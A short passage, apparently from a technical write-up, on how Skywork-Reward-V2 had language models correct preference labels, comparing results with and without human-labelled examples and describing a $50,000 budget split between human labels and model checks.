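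*Skywork-Reward-V2* measured the value of human guidance more directly. It started with public preference data and had language models repeatedly check and correct the labels. When the language models could see similar pairs that people had already labelled, the reward model's average score reached 83.0 after eight rounds. Without human labels to guide the corrections, it reached 74.5, only slightly above the 72.2 for the uncorrected data. The paper's sample budget of $50,000 therefore puts half the money into 50,000 human labels, at an assumed 50 cents each, and the rest into several million cheaper checks by models.
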